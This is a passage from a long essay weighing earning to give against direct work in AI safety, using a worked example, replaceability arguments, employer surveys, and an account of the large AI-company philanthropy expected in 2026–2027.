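Christiano thought two considerations mattered most, and they favour opposite choices. The one that favours earning is that most of the world's activities do nothing for any particular cause, so an unusual skill is much more likely to be useful to an employer than to the cause. This applies only to someone who chose a well-paid job because she is good at it, not to someone who entered finance merely because it pays well.

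Commitment favours direct work. A person who cares about the project works harder in ways nobody can monitor, and she adapts more readily when the plan changes. Christiano thought this effect was quite large. If Hannah and Alice have the same skills and market salary, direct work is the better choice for Hannah, because her commitment makes her *V* larger. He therefore recommended direct work to anyone who couldn't tell where their comparative advantage lay, and he thought effective altruists were undervaluing it.

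AI safety employers seem to agree that commitment matters. In BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, hiring managers in research, policy and communications said their main difficulty was finding people who can lead work independently and who care deeply about AI risk. However, employers have no reason to understate their needs, and a manager who values commitment may be confusing its effect on the work with the pleasure of having like-minded colleagues.

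### Who the next hire is in AI safety

Christiano defines the marginal hire as the best candidate who isn't yet working on the project. In a large project, the worst current worker is a good approximation. He uses the marginal hire to explain two terms that people often apply loosely. An organisation is *funding-constrained*, or held back mainly by lack of money, if its next hire is well suited to the work compared with her other options. It is *talent-constrained* if the next hire is a poor substitute or wants a very high salary.

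In 2013, his best guess was that the marginal hire at the Centre for Effective Altruism, a nonprofit that helps to run the movement, would eventually be someone sympathetic but not very committed, who would want about what she could earn elsewhere. He thought the centre's applicants at the time were more enthusiastic than that, so he suggested that some people might earn money to donate at first and do direct work later, once the enthusiasts had run out.

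Thirteen years later, AI safety has not run out of enthusiasts. Nick (2026), in *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, has the impression that every new job attracts hundreds of applicants with excellent credentials. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of published material on hiring, reports similar numbers for generalist jobs but adds that almost none of the applicants meet the employer's expectations. For senior operations jobs, the next hire may well come from outside the field, since few experienced candidates share its aims.

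Grantmaking is an extreme case. lukeprog (2026), who works at Coefficient Giving, writes in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that the foundation routinely hires fewer people than it planned to, and that when a strong candidate declines an offer, it often ends up with one fewer grantmaker rather than a slightly worse one. More money would not fill the position, and the grants that person would have made may wait another year.

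Scott Alexander, a blogger who sometimes advises another funder, objected that he could immediately name five safety organisations able to make good use of an extra $10 million. lukeprog replied that good organisations may still lack money for reasons such as wanting to depend less on Coefficient Giving or waiting for a grantmaker to have time to look at them again. A donation could still pay for a new hire at such an organisation, even in a year when extra money would not add a grantmaker.

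So the marginal hire differs from job to job, and Hannah's threshold depends on who that hire is. The table uses her $75,000 donation and the $150,000 that the nonprofit would spend on her. The outsider's cost and productivity are guesses.

| Whom the money would hire | Yearly cost to the field | Units added | *v* Hannah needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiast with no other way into the field | $150,000 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
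| Enthusiast who would otherwise donate $75,000 a year | $225,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Enthusiast who would otherwise do safety work worth 0.5 units | $150,000 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Outsider on market pay, less committed | $275,000 | 0.8 | 0.65 |
| Nobody suitable, and the money stays idle | none | 0 | close to 0 |

If Hannah's donation would pay an able junior researcher with no other opening, she has to be much better than the junior to justify leaving her job. If she earned the same salary but her donation would pay a mediocre head of operations recruited from a bank, she could be worse than an ordinary researcher and still do more good by taking a safety job herself.

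When most of the possible hires are enthusiasts, some of them have to earn to pay for the others' direct work. Christiano's rule is that those with the strongest comparative advantage in earning should do so, and the number of posts and donors needed determines how many people that is. If there are two direct workers for every donor, the third of the group with the strongest comparative advantage in earning should earn.

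If people like Hannah were the field's only funders, each direct worker would need two donors giving $75,000 each, so two-thirds of the group should earn to give. If foundations paid 90% of the cost, each worker would need only $15,000 from individual donors. One donor could then support five workers, so only a sixth of the group should earn to give.

Hannah can learn something about her own case by asking an employer what its next hire would be like and whether that person is better suited to the job than she is, given what else each of them could do. Christiano prefers this to asking what donation the employer would accept instead of her. The employer knows its candidates but can only guess at her earning potential.

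### Who moves when someone takes a job

Every job that Hannah might take has other candidates. MacAskill gives the example of a charity worker who saves ten lives a week where her replacement would have saved nine, so the difference she makes is one life a week. A lucrative job also has other candidates, but whoever took it instead of Hannah would probably donate very little, so charities would lose most of her donations if she turned it down. Early advocates of earning to give relied on this *replaceability* argument.

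The gap between the best candidate and the next best depends on how much applicants vary. 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) simulated pools of applicants on a spreadsheet. When ability followed a bell curve, the gap shrank as more people applied and levelled out at about 0.3 standard deviations. When ability followed a lognormal curve, which has a long upper tail, the gap grew. A larger pool contains more near-equals, but it is also more likely to include someone exceptional. The gap between the tenth and eleventh candidates was only a twentieth of the gap between the first and second, so an organisation hiring ten people at once may struggle to choose the last one.

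Judging by their citations, the physicists' ability varied slightly more than is needed for the gap between the best and second-best applicants to grow with the number of applicants. If 100 such people applied for a job, the best would typically be about 18% better than the second best. But employers don't observe ability. If they rank applicants by structured interview, which correlates at 0.42 with performance, their first choice will be only about 7% better than their second. 80,000 Hours also found that errors in assessment shrank the gap. It warned that actual applicants may differ less than the whole population, since poor candidates don't apply and the best often want more senior jobs.

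If that were the end of the matter, Hannah would achieve very little by taking a job that somebody else wanted. But the person who misses out does something else. Benjamin Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, a thesis from the first years of 80,000 Hours, criticises the simple comparison between a worker and her replacement for ignoring the chain of replacements that follows. *Replaceability with differing priorities*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, writes out the chain as a sum. If Hannah takes a post from Priya, and Priya then takes one from Tom, the total effect is

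(Hannah − Priya in the first post) + (Priya − Tom in the second post) + whatever Tom does next.

Suppose Hannah would produce 2 units in the first post and Priya 1.8, while Priya would produce 1.5 in the second post and Tom 1.3. Hannah's effect is 0.4 units, 0.2 in each post, before counting what Tom does instead. Her donation would have bought 0.5 units. The nonprofits' salaries don't affect the comparison, because donors would have paid them whoever held the posts.

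If Tom leaves the field for an ordinary job and gives nothing, Hannah should keep donating. If he earns to give and donates $60,000 a year, which pays for 0.4 units, her total is 0.8 and she should take the job. If he fills a third post that would otherwise have stayed empty for lack of a suitable person, and produces 0.9 units there, her total is 1.3. Hannah's advantage over Priya is 0.2 in all three cases.

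Finding out what Tom will do is hard, but asking about Priya is easy. 80,000 Hours suggests asking a hiring manager what the other candidates would do if they didn't get the job. The better their alternatives, the more good Hannah does by taking the job, since she frees them to do something useful.

The post on differing priorities adds that people further along the chain are less likely to share the aims of the person who started it. If only a tenth of the community shares Hannah's view of which problem matters most, she might count the later steps at as little as a tenth of their value. Tom's 0.9 units would then count as 0.09 if he went to work on something else. This discount favours donations and jobs that would otherwise stay empty, because most of their effect comes at the first step. It matters most for jobs such as general fundraising for effective altruism, which attract people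 with varied priorities. It matters less for AI safety jobs, because the candidates are likely to keep working on the problem if they can find another opening.

Some new employees take nobody's place. Kuhn points out in *Replaceability arguments are overblown* that firms such as Jane Street, a trading company, hire every qualified person they can find instead of filling a fixed number of posts. Coefficient Giving's unfilled grantmaking posts suggest that it does something similar for that role. In such cases, *v* is the person's whole output.

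Economists would expect one more applicant to create part of a job even in an ordinary market. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* gives an example in which one extra worker lowers the wage from $15.01 to $15.00. If the lower wage has a 50% chance of leading an employer to hire someone it had turned away at the higher one, employment rises by half a job on average. The article acknowledges that a real firm may not respond to a single worker. A nonprofit with a fixed pay scale is even less likely to respond.

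80,000 Hours changed its mind about how much weight to put on replaceability. In *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015), Todd apologises that it sometimes suggested the direct impact of a job is close to zero, which may have discouraged people from working at organisations like his own. He thinks most people can't estimate the effect of replaceability well enough to rely on it, and that anyone with good personal fit for a job probably isn't very replaceable. He still thinks few people would have made a large donor's gifts in her place, but he considers this a fairly weak reason to earn to give compared with an unusual talent for earning.

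### Weaker hires and cheaper ones

The money might hire someone less productive than Hannah. Christiano notes that a worker who is two-thirds as productive can be worth much less than two-thirds as much, because she needs as much training and management as anyone else. In some cases an employer wouldn't want her at any salary.

Suppose a supervisor would produce 4 units a year working alone and each junior takes a tenth of his time, reducing his output by 0.4 units. A junior who produces a full unit then adds 0.6, and one who produces two-thirds of a unit adds 0.27, less than half as much. Since $150,000 now buys only 0.6 units, the amount Hannah must add, net of her own supervision, falls from 1.5 units to 0.9. She has to produce 1.3 units if she takes as much supervision as a junior, and 1.1 if she takes half as much.

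A new hire takes up supervisors' time, which is scarce in AI safety. MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. It reports that each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the mentoring gets worse, so organisations may turn promising people away even when they have the money to hire them. Interviewees also said that junior engineers often accept badly designed code from AI agents without noticing the problems, and somebody has to rewrite it later. A weak hire may therefore reduce what a team produces. lukeprog mentions a similar limit on how many early-career people Coefficient Giving can take on at once.

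If Hannah needed close supervision, she would compete with junior hires for supervisors' scarce time. Her advantage over a junior is largest if she can work alone or supervise others. Christiano tentatively thought that management overhead slightly favours direct work for unusually productive people and earning to give for the rest.

Some work can be done by several competent people instead of one excellent person. Suppose a nonprofit wants people to read records of an AI model's behaviour and flag anything suspicious, and a competent reader costs $60,000 a year. Hannah's donation and her salary would together pay for 3.75 readers. Even if each reader, including Hannah, also took up $20,000 worth of a manager's time, she would have to read about three times as much as one of them to justify doing the job. She could fall short of that even if she were the best reader among everybody who earns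 as much as she does.

If a project needs someone with thirty years' experience of government, Hannah can't gain that experience in a decade, and it may be better for her to pay even a small part of such a person's salary. Christiano adds that people early in their careers can sometimes retrain easily in skills that employers are short of, and then fund specialists whose existing skills the market values less. In 2013 he thought programming might be one such skill, but he doubted that the labour market was neglecting the careful researchers he wanted to fund.

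### The flexibility of money

Donors can redirect their next gift more easily than researchers can change fields, which may mean learning a new subject. MacAskill argues from this that donors can fund the best opportunity now and change what they fund as the evidence changes over a thirty-year career. The first argument can be very strong when opportunities differ a great deal. He cites an estimate that the best health programmes in poor countries do 60 times as much good per dollar as the median one, but nobody has comparable figures for AI safety.

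Suppose Hannah must choose between two research topics that look equally good, and that after two years one turns out to be worth 1.5 times as much as expected and the other half as much. If she donates, she can give everything to the better topic from the third year. If she does research and can't change topics, she is equally likely to have picked either one, so on average her work is worth what she first expected. From the third year on, her donation buys 1.5 times as much as before, so the *v* she needs rises from 1.5 to 2.25. Much of the difference disappears if she can change topics after a few months' study. A software engineer who builds testing tools probably can, but someone who has spent years on one kind of mathematics probably can't.

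Christiano agrees that earning gives a donor flexibility, but thinks people overrate the benefit of being able to redirect money as the field learns more. The field learns what works because people do the work, not merely because time passes, and some of what they learn stays with them. If Hannah thinks the field doesn't yet know enough, she should compare doing the work that would teach it more with paying someone else to do it, and money has no special advantage there. The skills and contacts gained in that work are also worth more to someone who will go on to use them for the same cause. In 2013 he thought this favoured direct work, though he would have favoured earning if the best way to learn had been a project likely to end soon.

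A donor with a full-time job elsewhere also has little time to decide where the money should go. Hannah can give to a fund and leave the choice to its staff, but the fund needs a grantmaker with time to spend her money well. lukeprog describes dozens of projects that his colleagues think somebody should start, and getting one started takes much more staff time per dollar than reviewing applications.

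## What a hire is worth in donations, and how new money changes it

Suppose Hannah asks the nonprofit whether it would rather hire her or receive $75,000 a year, and it would rather hire her. She can then raise the sum until the nonprofit has no preference. That yearly donation is her *donation equivalent*. 80,000 Hours recommends asking this question but calls the answer a very rough indication of what her work is worth.

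### What the answer measures

By the rule for choosing between earning and direct work, an employer who reasons carefully will value a hire at *v* ÷ *m* − *w* in donations a year, where *v* is what the hire produces in a year, *m* is what a donated dollar produces, and *w* is the hire's annual cost. If Hannah would produce 2 units a year, and $150,000 both buys one unit and covers her annual cost, she is worth $150,000 a year in donations.

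The *m* in this answer is the value of a dollar to that employer, which may differ from its value elsewhere. Suppose a nonprofit has three years' budget in the bank, so another dollar buys it only a third as much research as it would buy at a poorer organisation. The nonprofit would then want $300,000 a year in place of an ordinary researcher. But a donor who can give to the poorer organisation instead does more good by donating than by taking the job once she can give over $100,000 a year, which would buy as much research there. 80,000 Hours mentions this correction in passing when it advises people to allow for some organisations achieving more per dollar than others. One contribution to the forum discussion *What do you think of "How Important is Marginal Earning to Give?"?* suggests asking several organisations, which would at least show Hannah how much their answers differ.

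One of Christiano's other objections to the question was that it leaves in errors that would cancel in a comparison of ratios. If Hannah is more capable than she and the employer think, she would do better research, but she would probably also earn more. They miss this connection if the employer estimates her research and she separately estimates her future pay.

The errors can be large because the employer subtracts Hannah's salary after estimating her work. Suppose she would produce 1.5 units, making her donation equivalent $75,000. If the employer overrates her output by 20%, it will expect 1.8 units and estimate her donation equivalent at $120,000, which is 60% too high.

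Christiano also pointed out that the employer has an interest in the answer. If Hannah takes the job, the nonprofit is very likely to benefit from her work, but if she keeps earning, she may change her mind or find a charity she likes better. An employer that expects to receive only a third of the promised $75,000 will prefer to hire her if her work is worth more than $25,000 a year to the nonprofit. The employer counts her freedom to give elsewhere as a loss, but she should count it as an advantage of donating. She can reduce the problem by asking the employer to assume that the money is guaranteed, or by asking a grantmaker who knows the nonprofit but doesn't work there.

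The question is about one job and one year's donations, but Hannah is choosing a career. She and the employer both have to guess whether the current offer is typical of what she could do later.

### What organisation leaders have answered

In a 2017 survey, reported in *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?*, 80,000 Hours asked leaders of effective altruist organisations how large a donation they would give up to keep a recent hire for three years. For junior staff, the median answer was $250,000, and about a third of answers were above $500,000. For senior staff, some leaders named more than $10 million. The sample left out several organisations that people in the movement support, including the Center for Human-Compatible AI, one of the few academic groups then working on AI safety.

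The median for junior hires is about $83,000 a year, so a software engineer able to give $75,000 was roughly as valuable to a typical respondent as its latest junior hire. This is less dramatic than the headline figures suggest, and the answers about senior hires are a poor guide for someone who would start in a junior role.

Leaders in 80,000 Hours' *2018 talent gaps survey* usually said they would give up several hundred thousand dollars to have the right person for a junior post available three years earlier, and over a million for a senior one. 80,000 Hours warned that the figures were high partly because the posts needed rare combinations of skills, so readers shouldn't necessarily aim for those posts.

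Many readers doubted the answers. The organisations were hiring slowly, perhaps 30 to 50 people a year between them, and they turned away applicants who seemed well qualified. agent18's *An analysis on if EA is Talent constrained* collected cases of employers filling posts without trouble. Open Philanthropy wanted five general researchers in 2018 and hired five. The research group Rethink Priorities reported no problem finding junior staff.

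These facts fit the survey if the leaders were valuing people they had already chosen and trained. An organisation that loses a proven colleague has to search again, spend months training a replacement and risk a bad choice. A stranger who applies for the job doesn't yet save it any of this. The leaders could also name a large figure without giving anything up, since nobody was going to offer them the money.

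The *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 talent need survey*, which collected answers from people who run effective altruist organisations, gives separate averages for filling a post at all and for getting the first choice rather than the second. The earlier questions combined the two. The bottom row of the table is the difference between the other two rows.

| Average value to the organisation | Junior | Senior |
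|---|---|---|
| A hire compared with an empty post | $272,000 | $1,450,000 |
| First choice compared with second choice | $89,000 | $455,000 |
| Second choice compared with an empty post | $183,000 | $995,000 |

An employer would therefore still get about two-thirds of the value of a hire if its first choice turned the job down. Hannah would donate $225,000 over three years. If the figures describe a hire who stays about that long, an employer filling a junior post should prefer her money if it has a good second candidate, and should prefer to hire her if the post would otherwise stay empty. For a senior post, even the difference in value between the first and second candidates is more than she could donate.

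One leader who names a huge sum can move these averages a long way, because there were so few answers. The organisations said they could productively use another $86.25 million in the following year, an average of $7.84 million each, which implies only eleven answers to that question.

Nobody seems to have published a survey that asks only AI safety employers what a hire is worth in donations. The nearest thing is a claim about one job. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* quotes Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving, who says a new grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. If that money would otherwise wait a year, and waiting lowers its value by a tenth, one missing grantmaker costs the field as much as losing $3 million. But the $30 million figure comes from an employer trying to recruit, and the article discloses that Coefficient Giving is the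 main funder of 80,000 Hours.

### An estimate that compares research with malaria nets

Hazem (2026), in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, tried to calculate a donation equivalent without asking an employer. He was a first-year university student deciding whether to become a safety researcher or an entrepreneur who gives money away. He multiplied the chance of an AI catastrophe by the share of that risk a new researcher might remove, and by the number of present and future people who would be saved. He estimated that a new graduate's research would do as much good as giving $5.1 million a year to GiveWell's recommended charities, which mostly work on health in poor countries.

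The answer depends mainly on inputs that nobody can measure. Hazem assumed a 0.75% chance of catastrophe, and that each doubling of all the safety research ever done removes 5% of the risk. A group of people with good records in other kinds of prediction gave a median forecast of 0.38%, which would lower his estimate to about $2.5 million. If each doubling of research also removes less of the risk than he assumed, the estimate falls to about $1 million.

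In May 2026, Hazem added a correction. He had attributed the 0.75% to Samotsvety, a team of forecasters, but a member told him that the team's 2022 estimate was 25%. He had used an AI model to find sources and had probably not checked the number. Changing only this figure to 25% would raise the result about 33-fold, to $170 million a year. Hazem now endorses the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

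Commenters objected that someone who takes these risks seriously would give to AI safety, not to global health. In that case, the chance of catastrophe and the number of people at stake are the same whether Hannah does research or pays for it, so they cancel out. The comparison then depends on how productive she would be, whom she would displace, and who would be hired with her money.

Hazem's own figures for these are modest. He assumed that a new graduate produces 0.3 of an average researcher's output in the first two years and that only 30% of this is additional, because someone else would probably have filled the post. So the graduate adds 0.09 researcher-years each year. If $150,000 would pay for a full additional year from an average researcher, the graduate's work is worth $13,500 a year in donations. If $150,000 would only hire another new graduate, equally easy to replace, it is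 worth $150,000. The graduate's own salary must be subtracted from either sum, so neither leaves a surplus. On these assumptions the graduate's work is not worth millions, and its value again depends on whom the extra money would hire.

### How outside money moves the line

In the group of 30 Carlies and 30 Daves, a Carlie produces 3 units in direct work or donates $4, and a Dave produces 1 unit or donates $2. Every $4 from a foundation lets one Dave switch from donating to direct work, because $2 replaces his donation and $2 pays his salary.

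| Outside money | Daves earning | Daves in direct work | Total units | A Carlie's donation equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 30 | 0 | 90 | $4 to $10 |
| $60 | 15 | 15 | 105 | $10 |
| $120 | 0 | 30 | 120 | $10 or more |

The last column is 3 ÷ *m* − 2. When the foundation arrives, it would take a larger donation to replace a Carlie because a dollar buys less, even though the Carlies are no better at their work. Once the foundation has given $120 and has more to give, no donation could replace a Carlie. If an organisation's leader says it would take millions of dollars in donations to replace a colleague, the colleague may be very good, or the organisation may already have plenty of money.

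The example leaves out people who could be hired from outside the group. Suppose anyone can hire outsiders for the same $2 salary, that each produces 0.6 units, and that they would otherwise donate nothing. If the foundation gives $120 and all the Daves still earn to give, the group has $180. It can pay the 30 Carlies and 60 outsiders, who produce 90 and 36 units, 126 in total. That is more than the 120 units the group gets if every Dave takes a direct job. All the Daves should therefore keep earning to give, however much the foundation gives. If outsiders produced only 0.4 units each, the total would be 114, and the Daves should switch to direct work.

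The dividing line is 0.5, because a Dave who switches to direct work uses up $4, enough to hire two outsiders. A large amount of new money therefore ends the case for earning only if the field runs out of people at least half as good as the donors would be. AI safety has thousands of people finishing fellowships, but supervisors are scarce. If that shortage limits how many outsiders can do useful work, the field will run out of useful ones sooner.

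More money also makes the research itself more crowded. People who argue for moving into direct work sometimes assume that doubling funding would make the next gift half as effective. Halving *m* would halve Hannah's threshold of 1.5 and Ingrid's of 5.7 if the next dollar achieves less because it hires less capable people or sits unspent. But if it achieves less because the best research questions already have people working on them, Hannah's own research would be worth less too, and her threshold would hardly change.

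### The money at the end of 2026

In 2017, donors gave around $9 million to AI safety. *Grantmaking for AI safety* reports that Coefficient Giving alone gave over $400 million in 2025 and plans to give over $1 billion in 2026. Other philanthropists will probably add a few hundred million dollars in 2026. The article's best guess is that philanthropists had spent less than $5 billion in total on AI safety by mid-2026.

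Far larger sums now depend on the value of two companies. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI, owns about 26% of the company, a stake worth roughly $220 billion at OpenAI's March valuation. The foundation has committed to spend $25 billion but has given no schedule, and its programmes include medical research and community projects as well as AI.

Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. About half of its employees take part in its donation match, according to the Hürriyet Daily News. In October 2026, the company announced that it would put 5% of its shares into a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, and its board may add more if the company's value rises far enough. Anthropic says these three commitments together cover roughly 20% of its shares.

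Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, which gives these promises a market price. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the sale raised a record $81.3 billion. That money went to the company, which has enormous computing bills. Charities will receive something only when shareholders donate their shares.

At the sale price, the founders' pledge was worth $112 billion. That was about 40% more than a month earlier, when *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) valued it at the company's last private price. Anthropic's prospectus calls the pledge voluntary and revocable. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, observes that the size of the fund, the match and the pledge all depend on the share price.

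The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that most holders of Anthropic shares must wait up to 180 days, until May 2027, to sell, and the founders up to 365 days, until November 2027.

| Source | Amount promised or held | When it can be spent | What limits the share for AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Over $1 billion planned for 2026 | Now | Too few grantmakers |
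| OpenAI Foundation | Stake of about $220 billion, of which $25 billion committed | No schedule | Other programmes, and its tie to OpenAI |
| Anthropic's founders | $112 billion at the sale price | By November 2027 | Each founder's own choice, which can change |
| Anthropic's employees | Shares pledged by about half the staff, plus the match | 10% now, most by May 2027 | Each donor's own choice of charity |
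| Public Benefit Fund | $55 to $75 billion, depending on which shares one counts | No date | Wide purposes, and no political giving |

Nobody knows how much of this will reach AI safety. Nan Ransohoff of Stripe estimated in May that the wealth of the leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to the money people intend to give, and 80,000 Hours quotes a range of $37 billion to $100 billion from her work. These figures cover all causes. Nonprofits in global health and animal welfare are preparing to ask for a share, according to the Associated Press, and the philosopher Peter Singer hopes the money will go to people in extreme poverty. The Public Benefit Fund's first examples were large gifts to ordinary nonprofits and payments to particular groups of people, perhaps those whose jobs AI affects.

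If 5% of Ransohoff's range went to AI safety, the field would receive an extra $1.9 billion to $5 billion a year, at least doubling its philanthropic income. A more optimistic published guess is that the founders will spend about a sixth of their shares on good AI safety work, or about $24 billion at the sale price, but its author tells readers not to rely on it. Even the low figure would matter to Hannah, whose $75,000 is already a tiny part of the total. She would need to know whether the next useful project would still lack money.

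### Moving early or giving early

Some people conclude that donors should now do the work themselves. Before the new money arrives, somebody has to found organisations able to spend it. Someone who joins the field now can also gain the experience it lacks, and in two or three years take a senior post that the new donors are willing to pay for but can't fill. Field-builders would become more valuable too, because each person they recruit would have a better chance of finding a paid job. On this view, earning to give will lose value every year as larger donors crowd out smaller ones.

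Jeff Kaufman, whose giving 80,000 Hours once used as its example, drew a different conclusion from the same forecast. He argued that if Anthropic's employees will soon have a lot of money and similar aims, other donors should give more now and less later. A project that would easily find funding in 2028 may fail in early 2027 because it lacks $50,000.

Suppose Hannah plans to give $75,000 in each of the next three years, and the value of a dollar halves after the first year. Her gifts would pay for 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 researcher-years, a total of one. If she used her savings to give the whole $225,000 in the first year, it would pay for 1.5. But those savings would also let her live without a salary while she looked for a job in AI safety. So both arguments can be right about the forecast, but she can't use the same savings for both purposes. An engineer who is fairly sure she will never leave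 her job should follow Kaufman, and one who hopes to leave soon should be slower to give away her savings.

Speed matters more if Rodriguez is right that the next 12 to 18 months are the dangerous ones. Applicants often wait three to six months for a large funder's decision. If an Anthropic employee first sells her shares in May 2027 and then gives to a fund, a researcher might not start work with that money until the end of 2027, while Hannah could pay the same researcher's rent next month.

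*Grantmaking for AI safety* describes a grant from Coefficient Giving to two researchers who were leaving a large AI company and wanted to start an organisation. Catherine Brewer, who works at Coefficient Giving, thinks the grant would probably not have happened if her team had been slower or smaller, because both researchers had other offers.

### What the large donors leave to others

The 30 to 60 people who choose grants in AI safety will direct roughly $1.6 billion in 2026, or $27 to $53 million each. If they can't handle much more than that, another $1.6 billion a year would require another 30 to 60 grantmakers, and much of the new money will go unspent until they are hired and trained. This delay weakens the case for moving into direct work because of the forecast, since pledges can't fund salaries until someone has time to turn them into grants. It also favors small donors who know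 a few projects well, because they can judge those projects themselves without waiting for a grantmaker.

The large donors also can't or won't fund some work. Good Ventures, the foundation behind Coefficient Giving, can't give to political campaigns and can do little to support lobbying. By early 2025 it had stopped funding many Republican-leaning think tanks, many think tanks outside the United States and research on whether AI systems could have feelings. Neither the Public Benefit Fund nor Anthropic's match covers lobbying. An American can give a candidate for Congress at most $7,000 in an election cycle, so a campaign needs many donors.

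The expected money poses a harder problem for critics of the AI companies. A comment on *The funding conversation we left unfinished*, a forum post about that money, uses the example of groups that campaign to stop or pause AI development. People whose wealth is in AI shares have a financial reason not to support these groups. The commenter worries more that other people may stop writing in favour of a pause to avoid annoying future donors, and that grantmakers may stop recommending such groups even to clients with no stake in AI. The commenter suggests that organisations publish the share of their income that comes from people with large AI holdings, and set a limit on it. Organisations whose judgement on AI policy the public most needs to trust should probably refuse large gifts from these people altogether. They would then have to replace the money, and a software engineer with no AI shares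 could supply some of it.

Coefficient Giving estimates that the opportunities it recommends to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as its own marginal grants in AI safety. If $150,000 of its marginal money pays for one researcher-year, the same sum given to one of those opportunities achieves as much as two to five researcher-years. Hannah's threshold would then be between 3 and 7.5, and would still be between 1.5 and 3.75 if new money halved the value of an ordinary grant.

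The estimate may overstate the value of those opportunities, because Coefficient Giving wants other donors to support them. The gap may also close, since Anthropic employees who give without the match can support a lobbying group as freely as Hannah can, and some surely will once they can sell their shares. But for the next few months, a donor willing to fund what the large foundations avoid has a better case for staying in her job than the totals suggest.

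### When the money disappeared

Some people now want to leave earning jobs because large donors are coming, and this has happened before. In 2022, the FTX Future Fund, which gave away money from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, seemed to have roughly doubled the funding available for AI safety within months. People left well-paid jobs to start safety organisations. FTX collapsed that November, and funding fell back to about its earlier level, with many more people competing for it. One guess is that hundreds of people made career decisions they would not have made without the FTX money, but nobody has counted them.

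The fund never gave away as much as people expected. According to a comment on *The funding conversation we left unfinished*, it awarded $150 to $200 million, some of it to bioscience firms with no clear connection to the movement. Some recipients had to return money or chose to. The post describes how the promise of money changed people's behaviour before the collapse. By spring 2022, members were complaining about applicants who pretended to care about the cause to get grants, and about online groups that shared ways to game the admissions process.

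In the example of the Carlies and Daves, losing money can be worse than never having had it. Suppose a foundation gives the group $60 a year, 15 Daves leave their jobs for direct work, and the next year the $60 is gone. The other 15 Daves still donate $30, which pays for 15 workers. Even if all 15 are Carlies, the group produces 45 units, half of the 90 it would have produced if the foundation had never existed. If the 15 Daves who left get their old jobs back, the total recovers to 90. If they have to take ordinary jobs that leave nothing to donate, the group does best by sending some Carlies out to earn, which brings the total to 75.

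Anthropic's shares trade on a public market, and charities can sell them as soon as they receive them. If the price fell, future gifts would shrink, but nobody would have to return past ones. This differs from the case of FTX, whose founder stole his customers' deposits.

But the large sources of money for AI safety now all depend on investors' faith in AI companies. If investors lost that faith, the founders' pledge, the employees' shares, the Public Benefit Fund and the OpenAI Foundation's stake would all shrink together. Large technology companies would probably also have fewer well-paid jobs, including the kind Hannah would want to go back to.

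Before she leaves, she can ask the nonprofit how many months of salaries it has in the bank and how much of next year's budget depends on unsold shares. If it has eighteen months of salaries and very little of the budget depends on those shares, the forecast hardly matters to her decision. But if it has four months and most of the budget depends on them, she would be taking the place of one of the 15 Daves.

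## Trying for direct work without knowing your fit

Hannah can estimate whether an AI safety job would do more good than her donations, but nobody has offered her one. Suppose she has to take six months of unpaid leave to prepare and apply. Her donations would stop, she would live on her savings, and she might return to her old job without an offer. Whether she should try depends on her chance of getting an offer, and she knows even less about that than about her *v*.

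*Advice to pivot into AI safety is likely miscalibrated* (MacKinlay, 2025) calculates how high that chance has to be. Its example is a senior software engineer in her mid-thirties who earns $180,000 a year and donates 10%. She takes leave to apply for jobs at existing AI safety organisations and returns to her old job if she doesn't get one.

| Input | Symbol | The engineer's figure |
|---|---|---|
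| Chance that one application succeeds | *p* | unknown |
| Suitable openings per year | *r* | 24 |
| Longest leave she will take | *L* | half a year |
| Cost of leave, per year | *c* | $50,000 |
| Discount rate | *d* | one third |
| Gain per year if she gets a job | *g* | $22,000 |

The *discount rate* is how fast a benefit loses value as she waits for it. At a rate of one third, a benefit a year from now counts for 72% of the same benefit today. MacKinlay measures impact by the size of the donation that would do as much good, and he values a dollar of her own pay the same as a dollar of impact. The new job would pay $60,000 less and end her $18,000 of donations. If her work there is worth $100,000 a year, the net gain is $22,000 a year.

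### The break-even chance

Consider one week of leave. It costs her *c* ÷ 52, and on average *r* ÷ 52 suitable jobs come up, each with a chance *p* of an offer. An offer brings her *g* every year from then on. At a discount rate *d*, that stream of gains is worth *g* ÷ *d* today, which is three years' gains when *d* is one third. The week is worth its cost if *r* × *p* × *g* ÷ *d* is more than *c*, which is the same as

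*p* > (*d* × *c*) ÷ (*r* × *g*).

For the engineer, the right-hand side is (⅓ × $50,000) ÷ (24 × $22,000), or 3.2%. If each application has exactly that chance of success, she has about a 32% chance of an offer in six months and breaks even on average. So MacKinlay concludes that it can be rational to try something that will probably fail.

The formula doesn't include the length of the leave. Each week is the same bet as the week before, so a longer leave increases the expected gain or loss but doesn't change whether the bet is a good one.

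| Chance per application | Value of up to six months' leave | Value of up to a year's leave |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | −$7,500 | −$12,500 |
| 3.2% | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | $10,200 | $14,900 |

This stops being true if she learns about her chances while applying. Suppose she thinks *p* is equally likely to be 6% or 1%. Her average estimate is 3.5%, so she should start. After six rejections, which take about three months, the lower figure is more likely and her estimate falls to 3.1%. She should then go back to work, even if her savings would last much longer. MacKinlay warns that application outcomes are correlated in this way, because someone who doesn't suit one safety job probably won't suit a similar one.

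The length of the leave also matters if her employer won't hold her job. If she fails and needs another three months to find work, at the same yearly cost, the break-even chance rises to 4.3% for six months' leave and 3.6% for a year's.

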